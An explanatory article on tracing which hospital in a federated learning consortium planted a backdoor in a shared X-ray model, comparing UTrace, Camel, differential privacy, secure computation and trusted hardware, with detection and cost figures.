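Adding two hidden numbers is easy, because each server adds its own shares. Multiplying them takes some preparation. Suppose x = 3 and y = 2 exist only as shares. In one standard method, the servers start with shares of two random numbers that nobody knows, say a = 10 and b = 20, and of their product, 200. They then reveal two differences, x − a = −7 and y − b = −18. These say nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. The product follows from

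xy = ab + (x − a) · b + (y − b) · a + (x − a)(y − b) = 200 − 140 − 180 + 126 = 6

Every term is either public or a hidden number times a public one, so each server can work out its share of 6 by itself.

The dot product of two gradients is a series of such multiplications followed by a sum. Division, square roots and sorting need many more messages between the servers. The order of the steps also can't depend on the data, because if the program skipped X-rays with low scores, a server could tell from its own workload which ones had been skipped.

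### The training record

UTrace saves information at a fixed set of checkpoints during training, 50 in its main image experiments. At each one, the servers store the model, the learning rate and a compressed gradient for every training record. They compress in two ways. They use only the gradient of the last layer or two, which saves most of the computation and usually makes tracing only slightly less accurate. They then multiply this gradient by a random matrix G, which reduces it to a short list of numbers but preserves dot products on average:

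average of (Gu) · (Gv) = u · v

In the main experiments, the short list had 64 numbers. A record covering 100,000 X-rays and 50 checkpoints would contain 320 million numbers. At eight bytes per number, each server would store about 2.6 GB. Uncompressed gradients for a model with a million parameters would take 40 TB.

Compression adds some error. Two perpendicular gradients have a cosine similarity of 0, but the similarity of their compressed versions is typically off by about 1/√64 = 0.125. UTrace draws a new matrix at each checkpoint, so these errors tend to cancel, and averaging over 50 checkpoints reduces the typical error to about 0.018.

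The hospitals don't have to supply their data again for an investigation, and may have deleted them. But someone has to keep the servers' shares safe and separate for as long as the consortium wants to be able to trace incidents. A few servers can do this more easily than all 20 hospitals could, because the work grows steeply with the number of parties.

### From records to a ranking

For an incident with input x and wrong answer y, the servers compute the gradient of its loss at every checkpoint and compress it with the same matrices. Each training record r then gets a score:

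c(r) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(gradient of r, gradient of the incident)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t. A positive cosine means training on the record pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, a record can't get a high score just by having a large gradient.

A hospital's responsibility score is the average of its k highest record scores, because averaging over all its records would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose the learning rates are rescaled to add up to 1, so that scores lie between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the culprit's 250 doctored X-rays score 0.8 and its other 4,750 score 0, while every X-ray from an innocent screening centre scores 0.1. The culprit's average over all its records is only 0.04, lower than the screening centre's 0.1. With k = 32, the culprit scores 0.8 and the screening centre still scores 0.1.

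A consortium has to choose k without knowing which attack it will face, and the best value depends on the attack. Rose and colleagues found that 32 worked well for several attacks and that values below 16 did worse. In one test with four culprits, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to under 40%, even though each culprit had about 625 doctored images. For another attack, 256 worked best.

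Hospital size also affects the scores. The 32 highest scores out of 50,000 records will usually be higher than the 32 highest out of 5,000, even if both hospitals are honest. In Rose and colleagues' experiments the contributors' data were nearly uniform, so a consortium with one very large hospital should adjust for size before comparing scores.

Finally, the servers rank the hospitals by score. They can publish the ranking or accuse every hospital that scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, Rose and colleagues trained models without poison, scored contributors for those models' ordinary mistakes, and allowed a false accusation rate of 0.1%.

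### Removing one contributor at a time

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, by Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, presents an earlier system called Camel. Camel makes a separate copy of the model for each contributor and trains the copy to forget that contributor's data, using the same technique as Poison Forensics. If forgetting hospital 7's data makes the incident's wrong answer much less likely, hospital 7 becomes a suspect.

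This works less well when several hospitals supplied the same poison. In a simplified model by Rose and colleagues, where the trigger never appears in honest data, the backdoor's probability p of giving the wrong answer changes as follows:

p after forgetting = p − f · (p − 1/C)

Here f is the share of the doctored records that the copy forgets, and C is the number of possible answers, so each answer would have probability 1/C after complete forgetting. With two possible answers and p = 1, forgetting a lone culprit lowers p to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.69. If four culprits supplied equal amounts of poison, forgetting one of them lowers p only to 0.875 and raises the loss to 0.13.

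Retraining from scratch without one hospital works worse than UTrace in this case. Rose and colleagues prove that if a model can fit both the honest and the poisoned data perfectly, changing the proportions of the two does not change which models fit best. The model would therefore learn the same backdoor from three culprits' X-rays as from four, and leaving out any one culprit would appear to make no difference. UTrace avoids this problem because, at a given checkpoint, a record's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it other hospitals hold.

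The formula also shows how a culprit might evade Camel, by giving many of the doctored images random labels. The model then assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes for those images, so p is close to 1/C and forgetting them changes little. In tests of this attack, Camel's approach detected 22% of lone culprits and none when there were four, while UTrace detected 99.5% and 95.3%.

### How often they find the culprit

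The main experiments divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 10 contributors. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against Camel's forgetting approach, with thresholds set for 0.1% false accusations in both cases. The table gives the detection rates for one and for four culprits:

| Attack | UTrace, one culprit | UTrace, four | Forgetting, one culprit | Forgetting, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: visible trigger and false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
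| Subpopulation: false labels on a group of similar images | 72% | 24% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Sleeper Agent: backdoor with correct labels | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9.4% |
| Witches' Brew: one chosen image, correct labels | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

For BadNets, the forgetting approach detected every culprit, but when there was one culprit, it also flagged 2.5% of honest contributors, 25 times the intended rate. UTrace flagged 0.02%. If these rates applied independently to 19 honest hospitals, the chance of flagging at least one would be 38% with forgetting and 0.4% with UTrace.

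The BadNets test was fairly easy in one respect, because the 2,500 doctored images made up about half of a lone culprit's data, compared with 5% in the X-ray example. Rose and colleagues also ran the test with 20 contributors, but with at least two culprits. UTrace detected 89% of the culprits when there were two and 43% when there were eight.

The last two attacks in the table are clean-label attacks, in which the culprit makes small changes to images but keeps the correct labels, so a radiologist who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. Witches' Brew used 500 such images to make the model misclassify one particular picture. The gradients of these images differ less from those of honest data, and Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing the attack may require more incidents or some knowledge of the type of attack.

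UTrace's ranking did much better than its threshold against Witches' Brew. The contributor with the highest score was always a culprit, even when there were four culprits and the threshold detected none of them. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whose X-rays to examine first.

Results on other data were also mixed. UTrace detected every culprit in one backdoor attack on a malware classifier and 33% in another, with a single culprit in each case. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to poison a model with gradients that do not point towards the incident, which would defeat the score.

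### Preparation and query times

For CIFAR-10, UTrace's preparation took 374 hours, or about 16 days, with servers that follow the protocol. Protection against servers that cheat raised this to 1,372 hours, or 57 days. The network and the required protection also make a large difference to each query:

| Task | UTrace | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, servers follow the protocol | 374 hours | 696 hours |
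| Preparation, servers may cheat | 1,372 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One query on a local network, servers may cheat | 187–217 seconds | 27 seconds |
| One query over a long-distance network, servers may cheat | 370–374 minutes | 73 minutes |

If the servers follow the protocol, a UTrace query takes 44 to 48 seconds on a local network and about 105 minutes over long distances. Camel is faster because it tests only one finished copy of the model for each contributor, while UTrace computes the incident's gradient at every checkpoint.

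A query that takes six hours is acceptable when an incident comes to light months after training. The preparation time is harder to accept, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 tiny images and preparing 100,000 full-size X-rays would take much longer.

UTrace also saves computation by first comparing dot products, which need no square roots, and then computing exact cosines only for the most promising records. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it kept 512 records per contributor. For text, this shortcut missed the poisoned records, so Rose and colleagues had to compute all the cosines.

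### Training with noise as well

None of the UTrace experiments added differentially private noise during training, so UTrace's detection rates are not direct evidence of how well it would work in a consortium that uses both secure computation and differential privacy.

The combination is possible in principle. The servers could compute each record's gradient and save a compressed copy in shares before clipping the gradients and adding noise to their sum. The saved gradients would contain no noise, much like the exact updates kept by an aggregator that adds noise centrally. But noise would still change the models the servers use to compute those gradients, and it might weaken the backdoor or the similarity that UTrace measures.

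The closest evidence comes from experiments by Fu and colleagues with TracIn, a score that sums plain dot products of gradients over training. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with and without private noise, using clipping in both cases. For a sample of test images, they counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring training images the noisy and noise-free models shared. The overlap was 52% at ε = 68, 46% at ε = 7 and 47% at ε = 4.

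Two random lists of 100 out of 50,000 images would overlap by 0.2%, so much of the signal survived. Tightening the privacy from ε = 68 to ε = 4 made surprisingly little difference. In another test, Fu and colleagues gave 10% of the training images false labels and used the scores to find them. Noise made the detection only slightly less accurate. These results are encouraging for tracing mislabelled X-rays, but the tests involved single records, with no backdoor and no contributors to compare.

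### What a verdict gives away

Secure computation hides the inputs but does not limit what people can learn from the output. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a certain patient attended hospital 7, a cancer centre. They could submit the patient's X-ray and diagnosis as an "incident". If the X-ray was in hospital 7's training data, its gradient would match the incident's exactly, with a cosine of 1 at every checkpoint. With k = 1, hospital 7 would get the highest possible score. With k = 32, the match would raise the hospital's score by 0.025 if it displaced a record scoring 0.2. Someone who could estimate the hospital's other scores might notice even so small an increase.

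The servers could block the simplest version of this trick by refusing inputs that the model classifies correctly. But tracing a real incident can also reveal information about the data. Fu and colleagues point out that a record's score can show that the record is rare or unusually influential, and that people can learn more by combining many approximate scores.

The incident may also be sensitive, because it is another patient's X-ray. Releasing a score to the owner of a training record can then leak information about both the X-ray and the record. UTrace's servers can receive the incident in shares without seeing it, but again this does not limit what the published result reveals.

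Differential privacy can limit these leaks if the servers add noise to the verdict before publishing it. The amount of noise needed depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most the score can change when one protected unit changes. Halving ε or doubling the sensitivity doubles the noise.

### Why scores have high sensitivity

Many scores have no useful limit on their sensitivity. Influence functions, for example, estimate a record's effect with the formula

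v = −(gradient of the incident) · (H + λI)⁻¹ · (gradient of the record)

H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss around the trained model, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that stabilises the calculation. In directions where the loss is almost flat, H is close to zero, so its inverse is very large. For example, if the curvature in some direction is 0.001 and λ = 0, the formula multiplies that part of the record's gradient by 1,000.

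Fu and colleagues found mostly near-zero curvature in a small network trained on handwritten digits. When they scored 100 training images against one test image, most scores were close to zero, but a few were several orders of magnitude larger. A larger λ would reduce these outliers, but it sets a firm limit only if it exceeds the size of the most negative curvature. The λ that gives the best scores is rarely the one needed for privacy. Even with a version of H that has no negative curvature, typical λ values of 0.001 to 0.1 would still allow a gradient to grow by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

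Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a record to many subsets of the data, have a similar problem because a single record can greatly change a model trained on only a handful of others. Fu and colleagues flipped one label in a small dataset of digits and measured the largest change in any record's score. Under three common ways of estimating Shapley values, the largest change was 4.6 to 4.9 times the average score. Under a fourth it was about equal to the average, and under a fifth it was more than 100 times the average. The true sensitivity could be higher, because they tested only one flipped label.

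Clipping the scores makes the sensitivity finite but the ranking less accurate. Suppose three records score 0.1, 0.2 and 10. With a limit of 0.2, the second and third records tie, although the third's original score was 50 times as high. With a limit of 10, the third still ranks first, but the noise needed for privacy hides the difference between the other two. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with influence functions, the estimated sensitivity exceeded the average score even after tight clipping.

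They recommend scores designed to limit each record's influence. One of their examples counts only training records within a fixed distance of the test input, but it was designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers and does not carry over to deep networks in general. UTrace's cosine is also limited, to between −1 and 1. A changed record can still affect every hospital's score by changing the shared model.

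### Publishing one name or all the scores

The amount of noise also depends on what the servers publish. In the following example, altering one X-ray can change each of the 20 hospitals' scores by up to 0.05, because all the scores depend on the shared model. The 19 innocent hospitals have equal scores, and the culprit's score is 0.5 higher. The consortium wants the verdict to have ε = 1 for each X-ray.

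If the servers publish only one name, they can add random noise to every score inside the secure computation and reveal who comes out on top. Gumbel noise is convenient for this because it gives a simple formula. With sensitivity Δ, its scale has to be 2Δ/ε = 0.1. For a lead of L, the probability of naming the culprit is

Pr[culprit named] = e^(L/0.1) / (e^(L/0.1) + 19)

With L = 0.5, this is 148 / 167, or 89%.

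Publishing all 20 scores requires far more noise. One X-ray could change each score by 0.05, for a total of 1 across all 20, so each score needs Laplace noise with a scale of 1, twice the culprit's lead. The culprit would then have the highest published score only 8% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. Ranking the noisy scores would identify the culprit no more reliably.

A shortlist is also less accurate than it seems. To publish three names, the servers could choose them one after another, using a third of ε for each choice:

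| What the servers publish | Chance that the culprit comes first | Chance that the culprit appears among the names |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 scores, or a ranking based on them | 8% | Always |
| Three names | 22% | 54% |
| One name | 89% | 89% |

So the consortium would be more likely to catch the culprit by asking for one name than by asking for three.

A method that always names somebody will accuse an innocent hospital whenever there is no culprit. The servers can add a 21st option, "nobody", with a fixed score. If they set it 0.4 above the innocent hospitals' scores, the results are:

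| ε for the verdict | Culprit named | Innocent hospital named | Nobody named | Somebody named when there is no culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 8.6% | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.7% |

At ε = 1, more than a quarter of investigations into ordinary mistakes would end with a false accusation. Raising ε to 2 would make innocent hospitals much less likely to be accused, but it would also weaken the privacy protection for each X-ray.

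### When training was already private

Private training would reduce the noise that must be added to the verdict. Fu and colleagues note that the guarantee of DP-SGD covers every intermediate model as well as the final one. The training ε therefore already accounts for an X-ray's effect on the scores through the shared model, leaving only its direct effect on its own hospital's score. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, changing one record can change an average of the top k by at most 2/k, or 0.05 for k = 40, and does not directly affect the other 19 hospitals' scores.

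Laplace noise with a scale of 0.05 would then be enough for an additional ε of 1, and the servers could publish all 20 scores. If the culprit still had a lead of 0.5, it would come first more than 99% of the time. The consortium would have to add this ε to the training ε and couldn't use the tighter privacy calculations that assume the intermediate models have no effect on what anyone sees. Nobody has measured how large a lead a culprit would keep after private training.

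A hospital could also receive scores for its own records alone. Fu and colleagues explain that if training was private and the incident isn't secret, these scores reveal nothing more about the other hospitals' patients than the intermediate models do. The hospital already knows its own records, so the servers don't need to add noise to protect them from it. An honest hospital could use the scores to look for doctored X-rays that an employee had planted, but a dishonest one wouldn't report what it found.

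All these verdicts protect the privacy of individual X-rays. If the consortium wants to hide a hospital's entire contribution with ε = 1, including from anyone who reads the verdict, the earlier limit applies, and no method can identify the culprit more than 13.6% of the time on average.

### Paying for repeated investigations

Every new verdict reveals a little more about the same patients, and the values of ε add up. Fu and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for any method that has to score many records or answer many queries. Suppose the consortium sets a total budget of ε = 4 for all investigations of one model. With the same lead of 0.5 and no "nobody" option, it could divide the budget as follows:

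| Investigations | ε for each | Chance of naming the culprit each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 8% |

Spreading the privacy budget over many verdicts makes each one almost useless, so the consortium would do better to reserve it for a few serious incidents. If private training used ε = 1, the combined privacy loss from the model and all the verdicts would be at most ε = 5.

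The servers should also save each verdict and repeat it if somebody asks about the same incident again. Repeating a published answer uses no more of the budget, whereas publishing a new one with fresh noise would. If radiologists find 30 X-rays that trigger the same backdoor, the servers can average each hospital's scores over all 30 and publish one verdict. Averaging does not raise the sensitivity, so the verdict uses the budget only once, and it may also make the culprit's lead more reliable.

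The culprit, Hospital 7, could also use up the limited budget by reporting a series of harmless mistakes before anyone notices the white square. The consortium could prevent this by requiring several members to approve an investigation, or by checking first that other images with the same feature also fool the model. This check uses none of the budget, because the released model's privacy guarantee already covers anything people learn from it.

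## Arrangements a consortium can choose

The consortium's decisions before training largely determine what an investigator can learn about hospital 7. The table compares five arrangements. "Cause" means showing whose contribution led to the backdoor, "violations" means showing who broke a protocol rule, and "names" means finding out which organisation used a pseudonym. Only the arrangement with validity proofs uses pseudonyms.

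| Arrangement | Who is protected, and from whom | What an investigator can establish | Whom the hospitals must trust | Main cost | What to settle before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level privacy with visible updates | Patients, from anyone who has the model | Cause and violations | The aggregator | Some accuracy | Which updates to save, for how long and for whom |
| Contributor-level central noise with a secret-shared record | Hospitals, from anyone who has the model and from any single server | Cause, and violations if the servers check for them | Servers that don't collude | Most of the accuracy, and days of computing | Who approves an investigation, and what a verdict reveals |
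| Secure aggregation with limited sums | Each hospital's update, from the aggregator | Sometimes cause, with frequent errors | Hospitals to send the same update for every sum | Extra messages | The groups, and the fewest hospitals a comparison may isolate |
| Secure aggregation with validity proofs and staged identification | Updates and identities, from the aggregators and other hospitals | Violations and violators' names, but not cause | Two aggregators, two committees, an issuer and a public log | Finding enough independent people | The rule, and the number of faults that reveals a name |
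| Contributor-level local noise with no record | Hospitals, from everyone | Almost nothing | For privacy, only their own software | Nearly all the accuracy | The clipping bound and the amount of noise |

### Visible updates

If the aggregator sees every update, an investigator can compute responsibility scores and check whether any hospital exceeded the length limit. But the aggregator's staff and anyone who breaks into the saved record can also study each hospital's updates.

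Record-level privacy needs relatively little noise. Suppose that in each round, every hospital clips the gradient of each X-ray to length c and sends the sum. Replacing one X-ray changes the total by at most 2c, so noise with a standard deviation of 20c gives μ = 1 over 100 rounds. That noise is 1/5,000 of the largest possible total from 100,000 X-rays. By the same calculation, contributor-level privacy, which clips each hospital's whole update to length C, needs a standard deviation of 20C, which is as large as the largest possible total from 20 hospitals.

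The model would still lose some accuracy. NIST (2023) warns in a draft guide to differential privacy that private training works best for simple models and very large datasets. The final version is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025).

The draft also explains why protecting a record may not protect a person. In its example, one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a café sold in October. A guarantee for each sale hides whether the customer bought 609 or 610, but somebody could still work out that the number was above 200. Similarly, a patient with five X-rays in the dataset gets less protection than the stated ε suggests. To protect everything any one patient supplied, the consortium can use at most five X-rays per patient and add five times as much noise.

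### A secret-shared record

The consortium can instead add contributor-level noise to the sum and split the exact updates into shares stored on several servers. After an incident, the servers compute scores from the shares, much as UTrace does, and reveal only a verdict.

If the contributor-level guarantee covered this verdict, the servers would rarely name the culprit. The member agreement therefore has to state that the guarantee doesn't cover an approved verdict, and all the hospitals have to accept this before training.

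Keeping the record also creates a security problem. NIST's draft distinguishes between releasing results once, after which an organisation can discard the original data, and answering questions over time, which requires keeping the data available and secure. A consortium that wants to trace incidents is in the second, harder position.

*FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, describes a training system that could support such a record. Each participant sends a short random seed to one server and its update to a second server. The update is scrambled with a long random-looking list that the participant and the first server can both generate from the seed, so uploads are about as large as they would be without protection. The servers compare the hidden updates bit by bit and add up each one's differences from all the others. They discard any update whose total is more than two standard deviations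 from the average, then add noise to the sum of the rest. A small network trained this way reached 90% accuracy on handwritten digits.

The servers hold the list of discarded updates in secret shares, so neither server learns which updates the filter discarded. The consortium could agree to save the shares and combine them after an incident so that an investigator could see the list. The list from any single round would be weak evidence. If honest hospitals' totals follow a normal distribution, the filter discards about one of the 20 by chance in each round, and each honest hospital would be listed in four or five of 100 rounds. A hospital listed in 60 would stand out, although it might just have unusual patients.

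The filter can also miss a group of culprits. If four culprits have the same high total and the other 16 hospitals have the same low one, the culprits' totals are exactly two standard deviations above the average, so the filter keeps them all.

The bigger drawback is that, with only 20 hospitals, noise strong enough for μ = 1 leaves the model almost useless, no matter how well the servers protect the record.

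### A limited number of sums

A consortium can add a few extra sums to secure aggregation, as FedGT does, which preserves accuracy and lets an investigator compare groups. In the grid of rows and columns described earlier, each hospital would mask and send its update twice per round instead of once, with a proof that both masked versions contain the same update. Given FedGT's error rates, a suspicious row and column would justify examining a hospital's X-rays but would not establish that the hospital was at fault.

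The consortium can also log which hospitals take part in each round, which takes up almost no space. NIST reports that most backdoors planted through malicious updates fade if the malicious participants do not take part regularly. If a backdoor grew steadily from round 40 to round 90, a hospital that was offline for most of those rounds is an unlikely source. The log helps only if the hospitals' attendance differs.

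The hospitals would also need record-level noise to protect patients from anyone who has the released model.

### Validity proofs and staged identification

A system like VeilFL can't trace a backdoor planted with updates of permitted length, so it suits a consortium whose main worry is faulty software or members that skip clipping.

Its anonymity is fragile in a group of 20. Mishra and colleagues note that the cryptography does not hide network addresses, timing or participation patterns. If hospital 7 submits its update from its usual internet address, a pseudonym doesn't conceal much. A hospital with slow computers might also be recognisable because it always submits last. The consortium would need a relay to hide the addresses and a fixed time for forwarding all messages.

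Mishra and colleagues also say that the authorities that trace members need appropriate governance. VeilFL does not specify who appoints the committees, how an accused member can appeal, or what happens if a committee opens an identity too early, so the hospitals should settle these rules themselves.

### Local noise with no record

Under contributor-level local noise, the hospitals don't have to trust the aggregator with their data, but they still rely on it to compute the sum correctly. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) points out this inconsistency and describes a method that lets participants verify the new model after every round.

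It also warns that systems can miscalculate privacy loss if they do not track it separately for each participant. With σ = 20, for example, a hospital that takes part in all 100 rounds has μ = 1, while one that takes part in 50 has μ = 0.71.

Deleting the noisy messages adds little privacy, because the privacy guarantee already covers them. Deletion mainly protects a hospital whose software added too little noise by mistake. For μ = 1, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 89C in every entry, so the consortium would have neither a useful model nor a practical way to trace a backdoor in it.

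### Trusted hardware as the aggregator

Hospitals that don't want to trust the aggregator's staff could run the aggregator in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's data encrypted in memory, so the machine's owner can't read or change the data. The hospitals can check remotely which program is running before they send anything.

In the first arrangement, this would hide the updates from the staff but leave them available to a tracing program on the same hardware. The program could compute scores on ordinary numbers, without the slow arithmetic on shares that UTrace needs, and release only a verdict. It could also draw the privacy noise itself. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that cryptographic methods in which participants share this task depend on the participants being honest, because dishonest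 ones can add too little noise.

The added assumption is that the hardware is secure and that its operator can't manipulate what goes into it. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second part is hard to guarantee. The operator can't read the protected memory but still controls the network and the disk. It can block messages so that the program computes a "sum" over a single participant. It can also restore an old copy of the program's saved data so that the program repeats a round. If the operator leaves out hospital 7 the second time, comparing the two sums reveals that hospital's update, unless the program adds enough noise to hide it.

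The same trick could defeat a privacy budget for investigations. If the program records on disk that it has used ε = 1 of its budget, the operator can restore the copy from before the verdict and ask again. If each answer has fresh noise, averaging enough of them would reveal the scores that the noise was supposed to hide.

Wu and colleagues respond by using several servers with trusted hardware. The servers jointly keep a ledger that nobody can roll back, and they save time by storing only the encrypted sum in it. The server leading a round must also collect reports from enough of the others on which updates they received, so it can't drop a participant unnoticed. In tests on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 participants, the system performed about as well as a single protected server. A hospital consortium could keep its attendance log and privacy budget in the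 same ledger.

### Consent to being traced

If differential privacy prevents tracing, perhaps hospitals could agree to give up some of its protection. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (2024), by Livni, Moran and colleagues, offers a way to define this partial protection, though its goal was for algorithms to credit the works that influenced a model. The framework lets an algorithm use k chosen datapoints freely, with their owners' permission and perhaps for payment, while every other datapoint keeps a privacy guarantee. With k = 0, it is ordinary differential privacy.

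The simplest case, which earlier research had already studied, fixes the chosen datapoints in advance. Let A be the chosen data, and let B and B′ be two versions of the remaining data that differ in one datapoint. For every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(A, B) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A, B′) ∈ S] + δ

The definition sets no limit on how much the output may change when A changes.

Livni and colleagues also let the algorithm choose which datapoints to credit as it runs, and it outputs a list of credits with the model. If a datapoint does not always receive credit, the outputs from runs that do not credit it must have nearly the same probabilities as if the datapoint had not been in the dataset.

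For example, a support vector machine separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap, and only the points at the edge of that gap determine the boundary. If the algorithm credits those points, removing any other point changes nothing, so it meets the definition with ε = δ = 0.

Livni and colleagues prove that under this version, any task that is learnable in a standard theoretical sense remains learnable with ε = δ = 0. The number of credited datapoints grows only logarithmically with the dataset's size.

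The result is less encouraging if the choice of datapoints must itself be differentially private. Either ordinary private learning works for the task, or the number of chosen datapoints must grow at least in proportion to 1/α, where α is the error rate. Roughly that many datapoints, times a factor for the task's complexity, would be enough to learn the task without the private data.

These theorems concern single datapoints, but the first definition still makes sense if each "datapoint" is everything one hospital supplies. Suppose 15 of the 20 hospitals agree to be traceable, and the other five keep contributor-level privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The guarantee no longer limits what an investigator can learn about those 15 from the model.

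A culprit can refuse and keep the guarantee's full protection, and clearing everyone else is of limited help. If hospital 7 had a 5% chance of being a poisoner before training, and the investigator knows exactly what the other 19 submitted, the model can raise that probability to at most 12.5%. To raise it further, the investigator would need outside evidence that at least one of the hospitals was responsible.

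The five members that refused consent would also contribute almost nothing, because the noise that hides each of them would drown out their combined update. The consortium might as well make consent a condition of membership.

The consortium also can't wait for an incident and then use a differentially private analysis to decide whose protection to lift. Livni and colleagues prove that a differentially private choice can raise the expected share of chosen datapoints with some property by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small term for δ. If each hospital has a 5% chance of being guilty, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a hospital chosen this way has at most a 13.6% chance of being guilty, the same limit as before.

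A hospital also can't waive its patients' privacy. It may agree to expose its own practice, but the record-level guarantee should remain. If all 20 hospitals consent on these terms, the consortium has effectively chosen record-level privacy with visible updates.

Relaxing the guarantee for the model also exposes the consenting hospitals to everyone who receives the model, including their rivals. Consent works better for the training record, because a hospital can let approved investigators compute scores from its stored updates after an incident without letting anyone else study them.

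### Guidance from regulators and practice in consortia

Official guidance recommends both privacy protections and checks for poisoning, but it can be hard to follow both at once. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, lists secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy among the possible safeguards. It also suggests looking for statistical anomalies in participants' updates to counter data poisoning. However, the server cannot examine individual updates under ordinary secure aggregation. To do both, a consortium would need either a system that checks hidden updates, such as FLiPD, or trusted hardware.

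The report also says that organisations must assess case by case whether someone could extract personal data from updates. A consortium that saves updates for tracing should therefore include them in its data protection assessment and justify how long it keeps them.

In the UK, RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to combine federated learning with other privacy techniques when their risk assessment shows a need, and to consider the cost and maturity of each technique. Under this advice, a consortium can choose weaker protection for hospitals than for patients if it can defend the choice.

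NIST's guidance on attacks against machine learning describes Poison Forensics as an additional layer of defence that can trace an attack to its source in the training set after other defences have failed. It also suggests recording where data came from and protecting the data against later changes. For differential privacy, it recommends testing the protection in practice as well as calculating it, for instance by planting artificial records and checking whether the model reveals them. One method it cites plants artificial participants instead, which would suit a consortium that promises contributor-level privacy.

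Privacy conflicts with tracing. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, an interview with winners of a UK–US competition for privacy technology, warns that privacy protections can make malicious data hard to detect and that a malicious participant often looks the same as an honest one with poor data. The competition used clean, unpoisoned data, so the winners did not have to solve this problem.

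Little is public about what working consortia have decided, but research prototypes show some of the options. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* simulates 10 to 70 medical institutions and explicitly excludes poisoning and backdoors from the threats it addresses. In the stricter versions of its protocol, participants sign messages about who took part, which could serve as a trustworthy attendance log.

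*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tests an arrangement in which each participant clips its update and adds noise, and the aggregator discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. The test is a simulation meant to resemble fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. Because the aggregator sees each noisy update separately, a consortium could also save the updates for tracing.

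### Two priorities for the 20 hospitals

If the hospitals care only about protecting patients, each can add record-level noise with a standard deviation of 20c to its own update before sending it. Every X-ray is then protected at μ = 1, even from the aggregator, and the aggregator can save all 2,000 noisy updates.

The noise hides one doctored X-ray but not 250. If each doctored X-ray's clipped gradient has a component of 0.2c in the direction that strengthens the backdoor, together they contribute 50c per round. Over 100 rounds, the culprit's lead in units of the noise is

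z = √100 · 50c / 20c = 25

The table compares this with stronger protection, at a false accusation rate of 1%. The last row assumes, as before, that a fifth of the culprit's whole update serves the backdoor:

| What has μ = 1 | Noise in each stored update | z | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X-ray | 20c | 25 | Almost 100% |
| One patient with up to five X-rays | 100c | 5 | 99.6% |
| Everything one hospital supplies | 20C | 0.1 | 1.3% |

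Protecting patients therefore makes tracing far easier than protecting hospitals does. These rates account only for noise, so an investigator would still have to distinguish a culprit from a hospital with unusual patients. The doctored X-rays' gradients would also shrink as the model learned the backdoor. If they averaged a tenth of the assumed size, the detection rate in the first row would fall to 57%. In that case, the aggregator could add the noise itself and keep the exact updates, but patients would no longer be protected from the aggregator.

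Suppose the hospitals also want to hide facts about their practice from one another, such as how many late-stage tumours each one treats. Record-level privacy isn't designed for this, because these facts depend on thousands of records. NIST cites several studies in which differential privacy failed to stop outsiders from inferring general properties of the training data. Contributor-level privacy would limit what the model reveals about any one hospital, but at μ = 1 it would ruin the model.

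A consortium of this size would probably have to settle for less than a formal guarantee. It could use record-level noise to protect patients, split each update into shares held on independent servers, and let the servers name at most one hospital after an approved investigation. No server or rival would see a hospital's updates, and an investigator would still have good evidence. But every hospital receives the new model after each round, and a determined rival might learn something about the others' patients from 100 successive models.
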